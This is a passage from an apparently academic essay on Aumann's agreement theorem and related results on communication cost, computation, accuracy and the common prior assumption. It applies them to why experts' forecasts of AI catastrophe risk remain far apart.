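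Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare in their model. With probability 1, two people who exchange posteriors reach in one step the probability they would have reached by pooling their information. The dice example is an exception because all six faces lead to exactly the same posterior, and almost any small change in the prior would break this tie. Suppose both people know that each die is slightly loaded, with its six faces coming up 16.1%, 16.3%, 16.5%, 16.8%, 17.0% and 17.3% of the time. If Ana rolled the last of these faces, her probability of a match is 17.3%, and by stating it she reveals her roll. The standoff also depends on ties, since every row has to contain exactly the same share of "yes" states. If the shares differed even slightly from row to row, Ana would reveal her row by stating her first number.

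This may offer little comfort outside the model, because it requires people to state their probabilities to as many decimal places as it takes and listeners to know exactly which evidence would produce which number. If Ana rounded to the nearest five points, she would say 15% for every face of the loaded die, and the tie would return. Forecasters of AI risk say 5% or 10%, and thousands of different reading histories could lead to either number. So among real people, indirect communication probably loses a great deal of information, and the estimate they agree on may be much less accurate than one they could have worked out by sharing their evidence.

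Where ties do occur, even the order of speaking can matter. In an example from Polemarchakis, Ana again knows the row and Ben the column, all six cells are equally likely, and each entry is the probability of the event in that cell. (He leaves the last entry open, and any value strictly between 0 and 1 will do.)

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 (true cell) | 0 | 0 |
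| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If Ana speaks first, she says 1/3. She would have said 1/2 in row 2, so Ben now knows both the row and the column. He answers 1, and they agree on the truth. If Ben speaks first, he says 1/2, which rules out only column 3. Ana would now say 1/2 in either row, so Ben learns nothing from her answer. The conversation ends with both at 1/2, although they would have learned the truth if Ana had spoken first.

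Polemarchakis has a similar example in which a policymaker publicly announces a fact that both people already knew. Their conversation would have led them to certainty without the announcement, but after it they agree at 1/2 and stop. Before the announcement, the probability each person would state depended on what he or she had seen. The announcement rules out the states that made those probabilities differ, so each would now say 1/2 whatever he or she had seen, and neither learns anything from the other's answer. Someone who wants two camps to learn from each other might therefore do better to ask for their evidence before publishing anything about where they stand.

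### Why nobody can announce which way the other will disagree

These results describe how a conversation ends, but real arguments seldom reach an end, and people keep learning new things outside the conversation, which can prevent convergence altogether. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that at any point in a conversation between ideal Bayesians with a common prior, one cannot tell another whether the other's later estimate will be higher or lower than the speaker's current one.

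The proof adds things up in the same way as Aumann's. It compares three quantities:

- *X* is Ana's present probability for the event.
- *Y* is the probability Ben will hold when he replies.
- *Z* is Ana's estimate of *Y*.

The argument uses the smallest set of states that contains the true one and is self-evident to Ana as she speaks and to Ben as he replies. Over this set, *X* and *Y* both average to the probability of the event given the set. *Z* has the same average because it is Ana's estimate of *Y*, so *Z* − *X* averages zero. If it is common knowledge that Ana expects Ben's number to be at least as high as hers, *Z* − *X* is never negative in the set. Since it also averages zero, it must be zero everywhere in the set. So Ana expects Ben's number, on average, to be exactly hers.

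In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an everyday example. A friend states a liberal opinion, and you take it into account and reply with a more conservative one. Aaronson argues that if the two of you were Bayesians with a common prior, your expectation of your friend's next opinion should equal your own current opinion. In practice, everybody expects the friend's next opinion to be more liberal than their own.

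The claim is slightly too strong when put that simply, and the dialogue on Aumann's four states is a counterexample. Once Ana has said 1/2, she knows that Ben will answer 1/3. She can foresee the direction privately because her number did not reveal which group she is in. If she were in her other group, γ and δ, she would expect his answer to average 2/3. But if she announced that she expected a lower number, Ben would learn that the state is α or β and would answer 1/2. Hanson's theorem covers such announcements, since it requires the expected direction to be public. Aaronson's version also holds whenever Ana's number reveals everything she knows that bears on the question, as it nearly always does in the 1982 model.

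Two people in a real dispute can check themselves against the theorem. One states a probability and, before the other replies, says whether the reply will be higher or lower on average. If the two met the theorem's conditions, the speaker could not honestly predict either. But a skeptic who has just told a worried researcher that the risk is 0.1% would readily predict a higher reply, and the researcher, after saying 25%, would readily predict a lower one.

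The words "on average" matter here, especially for small probabilities. Someone at 5% who thinks the other person is about to learn the truth should expect a 95% chance of a reply of 0% and a 5% chance of a reply of 100%. A lower reply is much more likely, but the average is still 5%. The same arithmetic gives the two sides very different limits at the medians from the end of the 2023 exchange. A skeptic at 0.12% who passes the test can give at most a 0.6% chance to a reply of 20% or more, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.12%. A worried expert at 20% can give up to about an 80% chance to a reply of 0.12% or less, but only if she expects a reply close to 100% otherwise. Few people on either side would describe their expectations this way.

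If Ana and Ben fail the test, at least one of the conditions is false of them, but the test doesn't show which. Ana may expect Ben's reply to stay low because she thinks he will ignore what she told him, and she may be right. Unlike Aumann's theorem, the test doesn't require waiting until both have stopped changing their minds, and it still works if Ben reads something new before he answers. Hanson thought these features should make the result easier to test empirically, although still far from easy.

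### What a transcript can reveal about priors

An outsider who sees only a finite list of the opinions two people stated to each other can almost never prove from it that they lack a common prior. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 2023 that almost any finite sequence of alternating opinions, however erratic, could be the start of a conversation between ideal Bayesians with a common prior. For example, the two could agree on 1/4 over and over and then jump together to 3/4.

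Their proof works backwards from the last number. It starts with a few states in which both people would hold that number. It then adds states, none of them the true one, so that the previous speaker would have stated the previous number whichever group they were in, and repeats this for each earlier number. In the table of 3,280 states, the 36 at the top left came first, and the other 3,244 were added so that Ana and Ben would give the earlier numbers.

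If one ideal reasoner states a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. Certainty amounts to a claim of proof, and a listener who knows the speaker is rational has to accept it. This does not apply to Yampolskiy's 99%, and it would apply to LeCun's "effectively zero" only if he meant exactly zero.

The theorem also covers conversations in which one person never changes opinion. That person may be an expert, in the sense that nothing the other knows could change the expert's opinion, while the other's opinion shifts several times before they agree. From the transcript alone, an outsider can't distinguish such an expert from a dogmatist before the conversation ends.

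Di Tillio and colleagues seem at first to contradict this with a criterion by which a record of a dialogue can prove that two people have different priors. In each round, both people state their probabilities at the same time. The criterion applies to infinite records in which both people's numbers stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. It also requires that each person's sequence, taken alone, is one that a single learner could produce with positive probability. Under these conditions, a common prior could have produced the whole dialogue with positive probability if and only if the gaps between the two people's numbers add up to a finite total over all rounds.

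Two people whose opinions stay a constant distance apart fail the test, because the gaps add up to infinity. If the gap halves in every round, they pass. Two people can also fail even though their opinions converge. In one of the paper's examples, one person's numbers only fall, the other's only rise, and both converge to about 0.307. From the second round on, the gaps are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so two people who share a prior would have converged faster.

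The criterion rests on the idea that two people with a common prior are, in a sense, one person with different information. An eavesdropper who shares their prior and hears only the numbers they state in turn must adopt each number as it is stated, because the last speaker would hold that number everywhere in the public set. The alternating record of two people's opinions is therefore also the record of a single learner's, and a single learner does not keep switching between the same two opinions. *The Communication Cost of Agreement* uses such an eavesdropper, whose expectation follows a random walk between barriers at 0 and 1.

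The two papers fit together because each swing in the stated opinions lowers the probability of the public set. Suppose the last number was 1/4, so the event makes up a quarter of the public set. If the next speaker says 3/4, the event must make up three quarters of what is left. What is left cannot contain more of the event than the old public set did, so it can be at most a third as probable as that set. A swing back to 1/4 lowers the probability by at least another factor of three, by the same reasoning applied to the event's not happening. The standoff with 3,280 states has four swings, so the common prior can give it a probability of at most 1/81. Its actual probability is 36/3,280, or about 1/91.

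Each further swing divides the limit by three. The limit never reaches zero in a finite conversation, which is why Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can always find states to explain one. A finite transcript therefore can't refute a common prior, but it can make one very hard to believe. Over an endless standoff the limit goes to zero, and the criterion of Di Tillio and colleagues rules out such a standoff by requiring a positive probability. They show that without this requirement, a common prior is compatible with any pair of infinite sequences that avoid 0 and 1.

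The upper limit on the probability of a swing depends on the ratio of the two estimates, so it is strict for small probabilities, where the bounds on approximate common knowledge were weak. Suppose that two ideal reasoners with a common prior take turns stating their estimates until each has spoken three times. The worried one always says 20% or more, and the other always answers 0.12% or less. Each return from 0.12% to 20% has a probability of at most 0.6%, and each drop from 20% to 0.12% has a probability of at most about 80%. Given the opening statement, the probability of such a conversation under their common prior is therefore at most about 1 in 54,000.

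The 2023 participants were not taking turns stating bare numbers, so this isn't an estimate for their exchange. It does indicate how quickly repeated disagreement at those levels becomes implausible between people who satisfy all the assumptions. If the disagreement persists, the assumptions become implausible taken together, including that both people update correctly and know this of each other. Two people with identical priors could plausibly repeat 20% and 0.12% all year if each suspected the other of bias.

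## How much talk and computation agreement takes

Ideal reasoners who keep exchanging opinions eventually agree, but this could take longer than a lifetime. Aaronson suspected that honest, rational people still disagree because they run out of time. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, a talk from February 2004, he described his initial conjecture that in some cases two people would have to tell each other nearly everything they know to agree even approximately.

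The conjecture is false. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the amount of talk needed depends on how closely and how reliably two people want to agree, but not on how much they know. Suppose Ana and Ben want their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their shared prior. If they take turns stating their current estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages.

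Aaronson says the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour about whether the sea will rise by 30 centimeters this century and, at least three times out of four, end up with probabilities within 25 percentage points of each other. Ideal reasoners with a common prior need at most 64 messages to reach that degree of agreement.

Other joint tasks take far more communication. If Ana and Ben each hold *n* bits of information and want to compute an arbitrary quantity that depends on all of it, they generally have to exchange a number of bits proportional to *n*, even to get within 0.1 of the right answer. Agreement takes less because their estimates only have to match each other, and both may be wrong. The match also only has to be approximate. To agree exactly, they may have to exchange everything they know.

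### Why the conversation is short

The proof tracks one quantity, the expected square of a person's opinion. This is the square of the probability the person holds in each state, averaged over the shared prior.

Suppose Ana has just stated her number and Ben has updated on it. Ben's new opinion averages out to her number over all the states in which she would have stated it. His opinion is therefore her number plus a difference that averages zero, so its expected square is the expected square of her number plus the expected square of the difference. If they differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the expected square of the difference is more than δε². Each message they send while they disagree that much therefore raises the expected square of the latest opinion by more than δε². Since opinions lie between 0 and 1, the expected square can't exceed 1, so they can send at most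 1/(δε²) such messages.

In Aumann's four-state example, the expected square of the opinions rises until Ana and Ben agree. Ana starts at 1/2 in every state, so her expected square is 1/4. After hearing her, Ben is at 1/3 in three states and at 1 in the fourth, so his is 1/3. After his reply, Ana is at 1/2 in two states, at 0 in one and at 1 in one, which raises hers to 3/8. When she speaks again, Ben's opinion matches hers in every state, so the expected square stops rising and the conversation ends.

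The number of messages would mean little if each one had to give an estimate to infinitely many decimal places, so Aaronson gives a version with two-bit messages. It again uses an eavesdropper who shares the prior, here called Charlie. Ana and Ben can both work out Charlie's current estimate. They take turns saying "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. If Ana and Ben are more than ε apart, at least one of them must be more than ε/2 from Charlie. That person will say "high" or "low" unless the other's message has already closed much of that distance, and in either case someone's estimate changes.

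The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but the constant is large. Aaronson shows that each of Ana's messages raises the expected square of Ana's, Ben's or Charlie's estimate by at least δε²/512. Because there are three such quantities, and Ben sends a message for each one from Ana, the limit is 3,072/(δε²) messages. Aaronson notes that he did not try to make the constant small.

| Estimates within | With probability | Limit if they state exact numbers | Limit if they say "high", "medium" or "low" |
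|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 75% | 64 messages | about 197,000 |
| 10 points | 90% | 1,000 | about 3.1 million |
| 5 points | 90% | 4,000 | about 12.3 million |
| 1 point | 99% | 1 million | about 3.1 billion |

For ε = δ = 0.1, agreement therefore takes on the order of a thousand messages. At five seconds a message, a thousand would take under an hour and a half, while three million would take nearly six months without sleep. Most of that difference comes from the crude messages. In another of Aaronson's versions, people round their estimates and add a little random noise before stating them. With the same ε and δ, this version takes at most 2,000 messages of 12 bits each, or 3 kilobytes in total, about a page of plain text.

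These are upper limits, and according to *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, on the order of log(1/ε) steps are usually enough for ordinary questions. But Aaronson constructed a question on which people who exchange exact estimates need almost 1/ε² messages. Ana and Ben each hold a row of coins, which together form one chain: Ana's first coin, Ben's first, Ana's second, and so on. The quantity they estimate starts at 1/2. It moves up or down by 2ε depending on Ana's first coin, then up by 2ε for each pair of neighboring coins that match and down by 2ε for each pair that don't. When Ana states her estimate, she reveals her first coin. Ben compares it with his own first coin, and his estimate moves 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals that coin, Ana compares it with her second, and her estimate moves 2ε away from his. This continues along the chain, with each message leaving their estimates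 2ε apart again.

Ana and Ben can avoid this by being less clear. Each sends a single message about the first few coins in his or her row. The report on the first coin is almost reliable, the next is a little less so, and the last is pure noise. If the reports were clear and then stopped abruptly, one person would be a full step ahead of the other. If clarity fades gradually, each small drop adds a disagreement proportional to the square of the drop, and the squares of many small drops add up to less than the square of their total. With this method, two messages are enough, however small ε is.

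The result extends to groups. For *N* people who can each talk only to certain others, on the order of *Nd*²/(δε²) messages suffice, where *d* is the largest number of steps needed to pass a message between any two of them. This bound is higher for a field in which news travels through many intermediaries than for one in which everybody talks to the same moderator, but again it does not depend on how much anybody knows.

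### What the guarantee leaves out

The chance δ is an average over the shared prior, so both people enter the conversation expecting to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson's result guarantees them nothing if the world is in a state that their prior made very unlikely. One can easily construct cases where, for some combination of evidence, the conversation in two-bit messages takes a number of steps proportional to *n*. Aaronson conjectures that for some questions no other way of talking avoids this.

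Because ε is an absolute distance, the guarantee can be nearly empty for small risks. Forecasts of 3% and 0.4% are 2.6 points apart, so they count as agreement at ε = 0.05, although one is about eight times the other. Suppose Ana and Ben share a prior of 0.2% for a catastrophe. Whatever evidence each may have seen, Ana's probability must average 0.2% over the prior, so the chance that it exceeds 5% is at most 4%. The same holds for Ben, so there is at least a 92% chance that both probabilities are between 0 and 5%. Ana and Ben therefore satisfy the definition for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 before they communicate at all.

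Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, make the same complaint with a more extreme example, in which one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and the other at one in a hundred. They extend Aaronson's result to a large family of other distance measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly the extra surprise, in bits, that someone should expect from holding one probability when another is correct. In a symmetrical version of this measure, the gap between 0.4% and 3% is slightly larger than the gap between 45% and 55%.

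The amount of talk needed still doesn't depend on what the two people know. Ideal reasoners need at most about 1.4 million messages of "high", "medium" or "low" to bring the average divergence down to that of the gap between 0.4% and 3%. So a stricter standard for small probabilities still doesn't support the conjecture that knowledgeable people need too long to agree, although this standard also averages over the prior.

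Two people can also agree and then disagree again. Aaronson shows only that they will be close at some point in the conversation. In perverse cases, he says, they could nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently at the next message. In his talk, he imagines someone happily saying that the two now agree and can stop. The other replies that he no longer agrees, because he has just learned something from her wish to stop.

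### What the listener has to calculate

Even if two people need only a thousand messages to agree, they can't do it in practice if each message takes a billion years to work out. If a state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible states, and an ideal Bayesian must assign a probability to each and update them all after every message. Aaronson therefore suggested computation as the other possible reason honest people disagree.

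He supposes that people have two modest abilities: they can work out the quantity in question for any one state, and they can imagine random states that fit what either of them might know. Ana first imagines many situations that fit her own evidence. For each one, she imagines equally many situations that fit the evidence Ben would have in it, and so on, with one level for each message in the conversation. When a message from Ben arrives, she gives more weight to the situations in which he would have been likely to send it. Her estimate is the weighted average of the quantity.

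Samples give only approximate answers, so if Ana's exact estimate is very close to the line between "medium" and "high", she can't tell from a sample which word to say, and the wrong word would mislead Ben. Aaronson therefore has people add noise to their numbers. A small error in Ana's estimate then hardly changes the probabilities of the messages she might send. By his standard, they succeed if a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and reads the whole transcript, can do barely better than chance at telling whether they were ideal Bayesians or only imitating them.

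The time this takes does not grow with how much Ana and Ben know, except for the time needed to imagine and evaluate a single state. But it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Setting ε = δ = 1/2 requires only that two people be within 50 percentage points of each other half the time, yet Aaronson's bound is then more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with about 11,000 digits. For ε = δ = 0.1, the same formula gives a number with about 30 billion digits.

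Aaronson admits that the procedure is not practical, but offers two replies. One is that computer scientists' first method for a problem is often hopelessly slow, but they can usually improve it once they know that its running time grows at a tolerable rate. He conjectures that the exponent could fall to the order of 1/(δε²). The other is that he assumed very little. People in his model can't directly imagine situations that fit the conversation so far, so they have to imagine a vast number and discard nearly all of them. Real people have had conversations before and can presumably do better.

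Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. Given the other assumptions, this is convincing for communication, but the evidence is weaker for computation. Even with his conjectured exponent, ε = δ = 0.1 could require something like 2^1,000 steps, far more than any brain or computer could carry out. He has shown that knowing more does not by itself make agreement harder to compute, but not that people can compute it.

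The assumption he finds most debatable is that Ana can imagine Ben's possible states of mind as well as Ben could. He defends it by pointing out that a state of the world includes what each person knows, so anyone who understands the possible states also understands what each person knows in them. But a brain that stores *n* bits would seem to need more than *n* bits to consider every state that it and another such brain could be in. He leaves this puzzle unresolved, though he suggests that only a tiny part of each brain bears on any one topic. Even so, a skeptic who has never worked with AI researchers may have little idea which experiences could have produced a colleague's 25%, and without that he can learn very little from the number.

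### When agreement also means accuracy

Under the results so far, Ana and Ben could agree on a number that is far from what they would believe if they pooled their evidence, as with the two secret coins. Frongillo and colleagues found a condition that rules this out, which they call *rectangle substitutes*. Roughly, it requires evidence to have diminishing returns, so that what Ana knows is worth no more to Ben than to an outsider who has heard the conversation but has no evidence of his own. Evidence is worth as much as it reduces the expected squared error, and the condition must hold whatever the two have already revealed. The secret coins violate it because learning Ana's coin doesn't reduce an outsider's error at all, but reduces Ben's from 1/4 to zero.

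The proof splits the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. If Ana and Ben nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so Ben would learn little from hearing which interval Ana's estimate is in. Once he has heard it, the rest of her evidence can't improve his estimate more than it would improve the estimate of an outsider who has heard the same thing. It would improve the outsider's estimate only a little, because it can only move that estimate within a narrow interval. Ben would therefore gain little from learning everything Ana knows, so his estimate is already close to the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. The same argument applies to Ana. It also shows that under this condition people who agree will stay in fairly close agreement, so the sudden violent disagreements can't happen.

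The guarantee is numerically weak. If ε stands for the average squared distance of the two estimates from their midpoint, the expected squared error of each is at most 10 times the cube root of ε. For the bound to guarantee a typical error of at most 10 points, Ana's and Ben's estimates would have to be within about 0.006 points of each other. The bound may be loose. Frongillo and colleagues also show that, when the condition holds, a well-designed conversation can reach agreement, and with it accuracy, using on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

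Evidence about AI risk probably doesn't satisfy the condition. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that a system could escape its developers' control and that it would try to. Ana knows whether it could, Ben knows whether it would try, and before they looked, each answer was equally likely to be yes or no. Learning what Ana knows would reduce an outsider's expected squared error by 1/16 and Ben's by 1/8, twice as much. Ana and Ben can still find the truth by exchanging estimates in a case this small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But many arguments about AI risk have this form, where several things must all go wrong and different people know about each. People who each know about only one step can't count on their consensus being accurate.

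*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) includes this work in a broader study of how to reason about uncertainty when a perfect Bayesian answer is unattainable. Neyman writes that limits on communication raise many interesting questions but are the most neglected of the constraints he considers.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, August 2026) shows that two people can agree on an action and still choose badly. The paper studies pairs who share the same interests, make different observations, and talk before somebody chooses an action. A problem's difficulty, *c*, is the length in bits of the shortest conversation that leads to the best choice. At any given difficulty, there are problems where the two people agree at once on what to do, yet their expected reward is no more than 2 to the power of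 −*c*/2, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the shortest such conversation is ten bits long, people who stop when they agree may get no more than 1/32.

Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement *lasting* if further rounds would never change the chosen action. If two people keep talking until their agreement is lasting, they are guaranteed a reward of at least 2 to the power of −*c*/2. This rules out the worst outcomes, but the guaranteed reward is still low. Reaching lasting agreement can also take a number of rounds proportional to the number of observations a person might have made. With a million possible observations, that is on the order of a million rounds, whereas either person could state their observation in 20 bits.

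Their alternative is an algorithm that plans the conversation. It sorts each person's possible observations into a limited number of categories beforehand, and the two people then tell each other only which categories apply. Whenever a short and useful conversation exists, the algorithm finds one that is nearly as useful. That conversation may be much longer than the shortest, but its length does not depend on how many observations are possible. The algorithm needs a complete list of the possible observations and their joint probabilities, which nobody has for AI risk. Still, the result is a reason to ask two camps specific questions chosen in advance rather than ask them to keep announcing how worried they are.

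### Doing without a shared prior

All these results assume a common prior. Recent work by Natalie Collina and her co-authors, cited by Bedaywi and colleagues, gives tractable versions of agreement that need neither priors nor full Bayesian reasoning. Those protocols instead require calibration, which means that among the occasions on which someone says 20%, the event should happen about 20% of the time. This should still hold when the occasions are grouped by what the other person said. A forecaster can check for calibration errors and correct them without listing every possible state of the world. For the agreed forecasts to be accurate as well, the evidence must again meet a further condition, though a weaker one than rectangle substitutes.

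This approach suits a doctor and a diagnostic program that assess thousands of patients and later learn who was ill. It works poorly for forecasts of extinction, because nobody can compile a record of how often extinction followed a 20% forecast. People could use it for smaller questions about AI that resolve every few months, and hope that what they learn about each other also applies to their forecasts of extinction.

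Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, keeps ideal reasoners but lets them start from different priors. His main concern is how people and AI systems could come to agree about what the systems should do, but his model applies to any group that has to agree on several quantities. For two people and one question, they agree within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ after a number of messages of order

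*D* + 1/(ε²δ²),

where *D* is the number of possible states. Aaronson's bound has no *D* in it. Part of Nayebi's procedure is to find a common prior, however far apart the original ones were, and with just 30 yes-or-no facts there are already about a billion states to consider. Without a shared prior, then, the amount that people might know once again affects how long they may have to talk.

With *M* questions and *N* people, the bound becomes of order *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²). With everything else fixed, doubling the number of people multiplies the second term by 128. This is an upper bound, so a group might agree much faster. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes that no method can avoid the slowdown when the number of questions or people becomes exponentially large. If the participants have limited computing power and receive noisy messages, the work needed to agree grows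 exponentially with the number of states, questions and people. A dispute about AI risk involves dozens of linked questions, from how fast systems will improve to how governments will respond, so agreeing on all of them could take far longer than agreeing on a single overall risk estimate.

### Whether the two sides have simply not talked enough

*The Communication Cost of Agreement* concludes that whenever two people disagree, there must be some reason besides a lack of time to communicate. This holds for people who meet all the other conditions. The medians after the 2023 exchange were almost 20 points apart, too far to count as agreement under any reasonable choice of ε. Two ideal reasoners with a common prior who state exact estimates need at most 2,770 messages to reduce the chance of a gap of more than 19 points to 1%. At five seconds a message, this would take less than four hours,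 while the participants each spent at least 25 hours.

They spent those hours giving each other reasons, which should have led to agreement even faster than trading numbers. So a lack of time alone is a poor explanation for their disagreement, and eight more weeks of the same kind of exchange would probably not have closed the gap.

Time may still matter if the two sides started from different priors. Nayebi's bound then allows for a conversation far longer than eight weeks, although it assumes people who are willing to settle on a common prior at all. If the two sides could not work out what each other's opinions implied, they may have needed more time to think rather than talk, or a better choice of questions. Aaronson set out to explain disagreement without questioning the common prior. When neither communication nor computation explained it, he decided that the common prior was the wrong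 assumption to make about people.

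## Whether rational people must share the same prior

Aaronson rejected the common prior as a description of people. It could still be a standard for rational people. If so, when two people knowingly start from different priors, at least one of them has made a mistake. John Harsanyi took this view in the 1960s. Economists call it the *Harsanyi doctrine*, under which rational people assign different probabilities only when they have different information.

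How strict the doctrine is depends on what counts as information. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) allows experience, upbringing and genetic makeup to count. On this reading, a forecaster who has watched hundreds of alarming predictions fail and an engineer who has watched AI systems improve every month have different information, even if both have read everything published about AI risk. But a gene that makes its carrier gloomy gives her no evidence about the world. If it counts as information too, hardly any disagreement could count against the doctrine.

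### Reasons to expect a common prior

The main argument for a shared prior, as Hédoin (2016) explains it in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, is that two perfectly rational people who know the same things have no basis on which to disagree. Harsanyi also thought that reason supplies principles for choosing a prior, such as preferring simple hypotheses and giving equal probability to possibilities that one has no grounds to distinguish. The equal-probability rule is hard to apply to AI risk because the result depends on how one divides the future. Catastrophe gets 50% if the only other possibility is "no catastrophe", but a third if the other possibilities are stagnation and prosperity.

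Cowen and Hanson mention an argument from betting that rational people should share a prior. Suppose Ana gives a hidden flaw a probability of 20% and Ben gives it 1%. Ana would pay 19 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the flaw exists, and Ben would sell her one for 2 cents. A stranger who buys from Ben and sells to Ana makes 17 cents whatever happens, so Ana and Ben together are certain to lose. However, each of them expects to gain, so only someone who cares about their combined money has a reason to object. The argument would also apply even if Ana and Ben shared a prior and only Ana had seen a test result, because the stranger could profit in the same way.

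Some economists also assume a common prior for a practical reason: they fear that a theorist who may choose a different prior for each person can explain any behavior. The game theorist Ziv Hellman describes this worry as a common defense of the assumption. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes that any behavior can be explained this way, and looks for results that hold without a common prior. Even if the worry is justified, it gives the people in the model no reason to share a prior.

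### The objections of Morris and Gul

In Leonard Savage's theory, the usual foundation for Bayesian decision-making, each person has their own utilities, which measure how much they value each outcome, and their own probabilities. Economists readily let utilities differ from person to person. Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asked why they would not do the same for probabilities. This is a good answer to the practical defense, since a theorist who is free to choose everyone's utilities can also explain a great deal. It is weaker against Harsanyi's main argument, because a probability, unlike a taste for spicy food, is supposed to fit the facts.

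One could try to treat all differences in priors as differences in utilities. People who maximize expected utility act on the product of probability and utility, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but exceptionally bad can act identically to someone who thinks it is likelier but less bad, if the values of the other outcomes are rescaled to match. In a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson rejects this as an argument for common priors, because the same move makes different priors equally harmless. People also mean different things when they call an event unlikely and when they call it unimportant.

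Hédoin adds a difficulty about social events. Two people may well agree on the odds of a lottery if they both think it is fair, but what happens in a society depends on what its members believe, including about each other. Even if principles like Harsanyi's exist, Ann can use them to predict Bob only if she thinks that Bob uses them too, and her own rationality doesn't guarantee that he does. This matters for AI risk because whether companies race each other depends partly on what each believes about its rivals. A defender of the doctrine could answer that the principles should also determine how confident Ann should be that Bob uses them, but nobody has stated principles that do this.

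Faruk Gul doubted that a common prior has any clear meaning for real people. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), he distinguishes two ways to interpret the framework of states and partitions. It may describe a real sequence of events, in which people held the prior and then received private information, like card players before and after the deal. Alternatively, it may only describe what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. In that case, all states except the true one are just notation for those beliefs, nobody ever held the prior, and Gul calls the prior stage "meaningless". Disputes about AI risk require the second interpretation, because a skeptic and a worried expert were never together at an earlier stage where neither had any of the background knowledge they now bring to the question.

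Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier time can be imaginary. He assumed that people with the same information hold the same probabilities and that they update by Bayes' rule, and he proved that such people have a common prior. He defended relying on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed" because axiomatic arguments do so all the time. Hédoin seems right to object that Aumann's first assumption is already the Harsanyi doctrine, so the proof will convince only those who accept it. The imaginary situation is also easy to describe only when it removes little of what a person knows. Ana knows what she would think without her test result, but if we also take away her language, her schooling and everything she has heard about machines, it is unclear whose opinion we are asking for.

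There is a better answer to Gul. Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, give the common prior a meaning that refers only to present beliefs. They use an example of Gul's in which one person, here Ana, knows whether it is raining and the other, Ben, doesn't. Depending on what Ben has seen, he gives rain a probability of either 40% or 50%. Ana doesn't know which, and considers the two equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. Now imagine a ticket that pays the following amounts:

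| | Ben gives rain 40% | Ben gives rain 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 cents | 22 cents |
| No rain | 20 cents | 2 cents |

Ana knows the row and gives each column a chance of one half, so she values the ticket at 11 cents in either row. Ben knows the column. He expects 60% of 20 cents in the left column and half of 24 cents in the right, so he values the ticket at 12 cents in either column. They therefore agree to disagree about the ticket's value, although there is no event, such as rain, for which their probabilities are both common knowledge and different.

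No common prior could produce these beliefs. Ana expects Ben to see the same evidence in rain as in sunshine, so by her beliefs his evidence is unrelated to the weather. If Ben shared her prior, he would give rain the same probability whatever he had seen, but his probability depends on what he saw. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people's beliefs fit a common prior, in a suitably local sense, exactly when they do not agree to disagree about any aspect of those beliefs.

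So the common prior assumption has a definite meaning even for people who were never without information. But under this interpretation, it is nearly equivalent to the conclusion of Aumann's theorem. Someone who doubts that skeptics and worried experts must end up agreeing will doubt, for the same reason, that they have a common prior.

### One rational opinion or several

Philosophers have a parallel dispute between *uniqueness*, the thesis that a given body of evidence permits exactly one rational opinion on a question, and *permissivism*, the view that it sometimes permits several. If uniqueness applies to exact probabilities, even for someone with no evidence, then all fully rational people have the same prior. Lederman defends uniqueness, which is why he constructed examples of people who share a prior and still openly disagree. If such people are possible, reasonable disagreement does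 not refute uniqueness.

Roger White argued for uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). If the evidence in a trial permitted a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, she could take a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random and be sure her opinion was rational. Weighing the evidence would have no advantage over the pill, which seems absurd. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people judge evidence by standards, and that each person expects her own standards to lead her to the truth more reliably than other standards would. A juror therefore has a reason to refuse the pill, even if she admits that someone with other standards is also rational.

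People in the AI dispute do seem to differ in standards of this sort. One person distrusts any long argument about an unprecedented event until similar arguments have a record of success. Another thinks a plausible mechanism is enough to take a danger seriously, and neither standard is obviously unreasonable.

Even if permissivism is true, people whose opinions predictably move apart are irrational under the standard Bayesian assumptions, as Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*. This is because a Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If her probability is 5% and she expects a year among AI safety researchers to raise it to 20% on average, it should already be 20%. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, so he rejects the standard assumptions.

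### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

The permissivist reply raises the question of how people came by their standards. Hanson (2006) bases an argument for common priors on this question in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. Someone who is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that an experimenter implanted the conviction in his brain, should presumably give it up. Hanson asks whether a woman is in a similar position if she is more optimistic than her sister only because she happened to inherit different genes.

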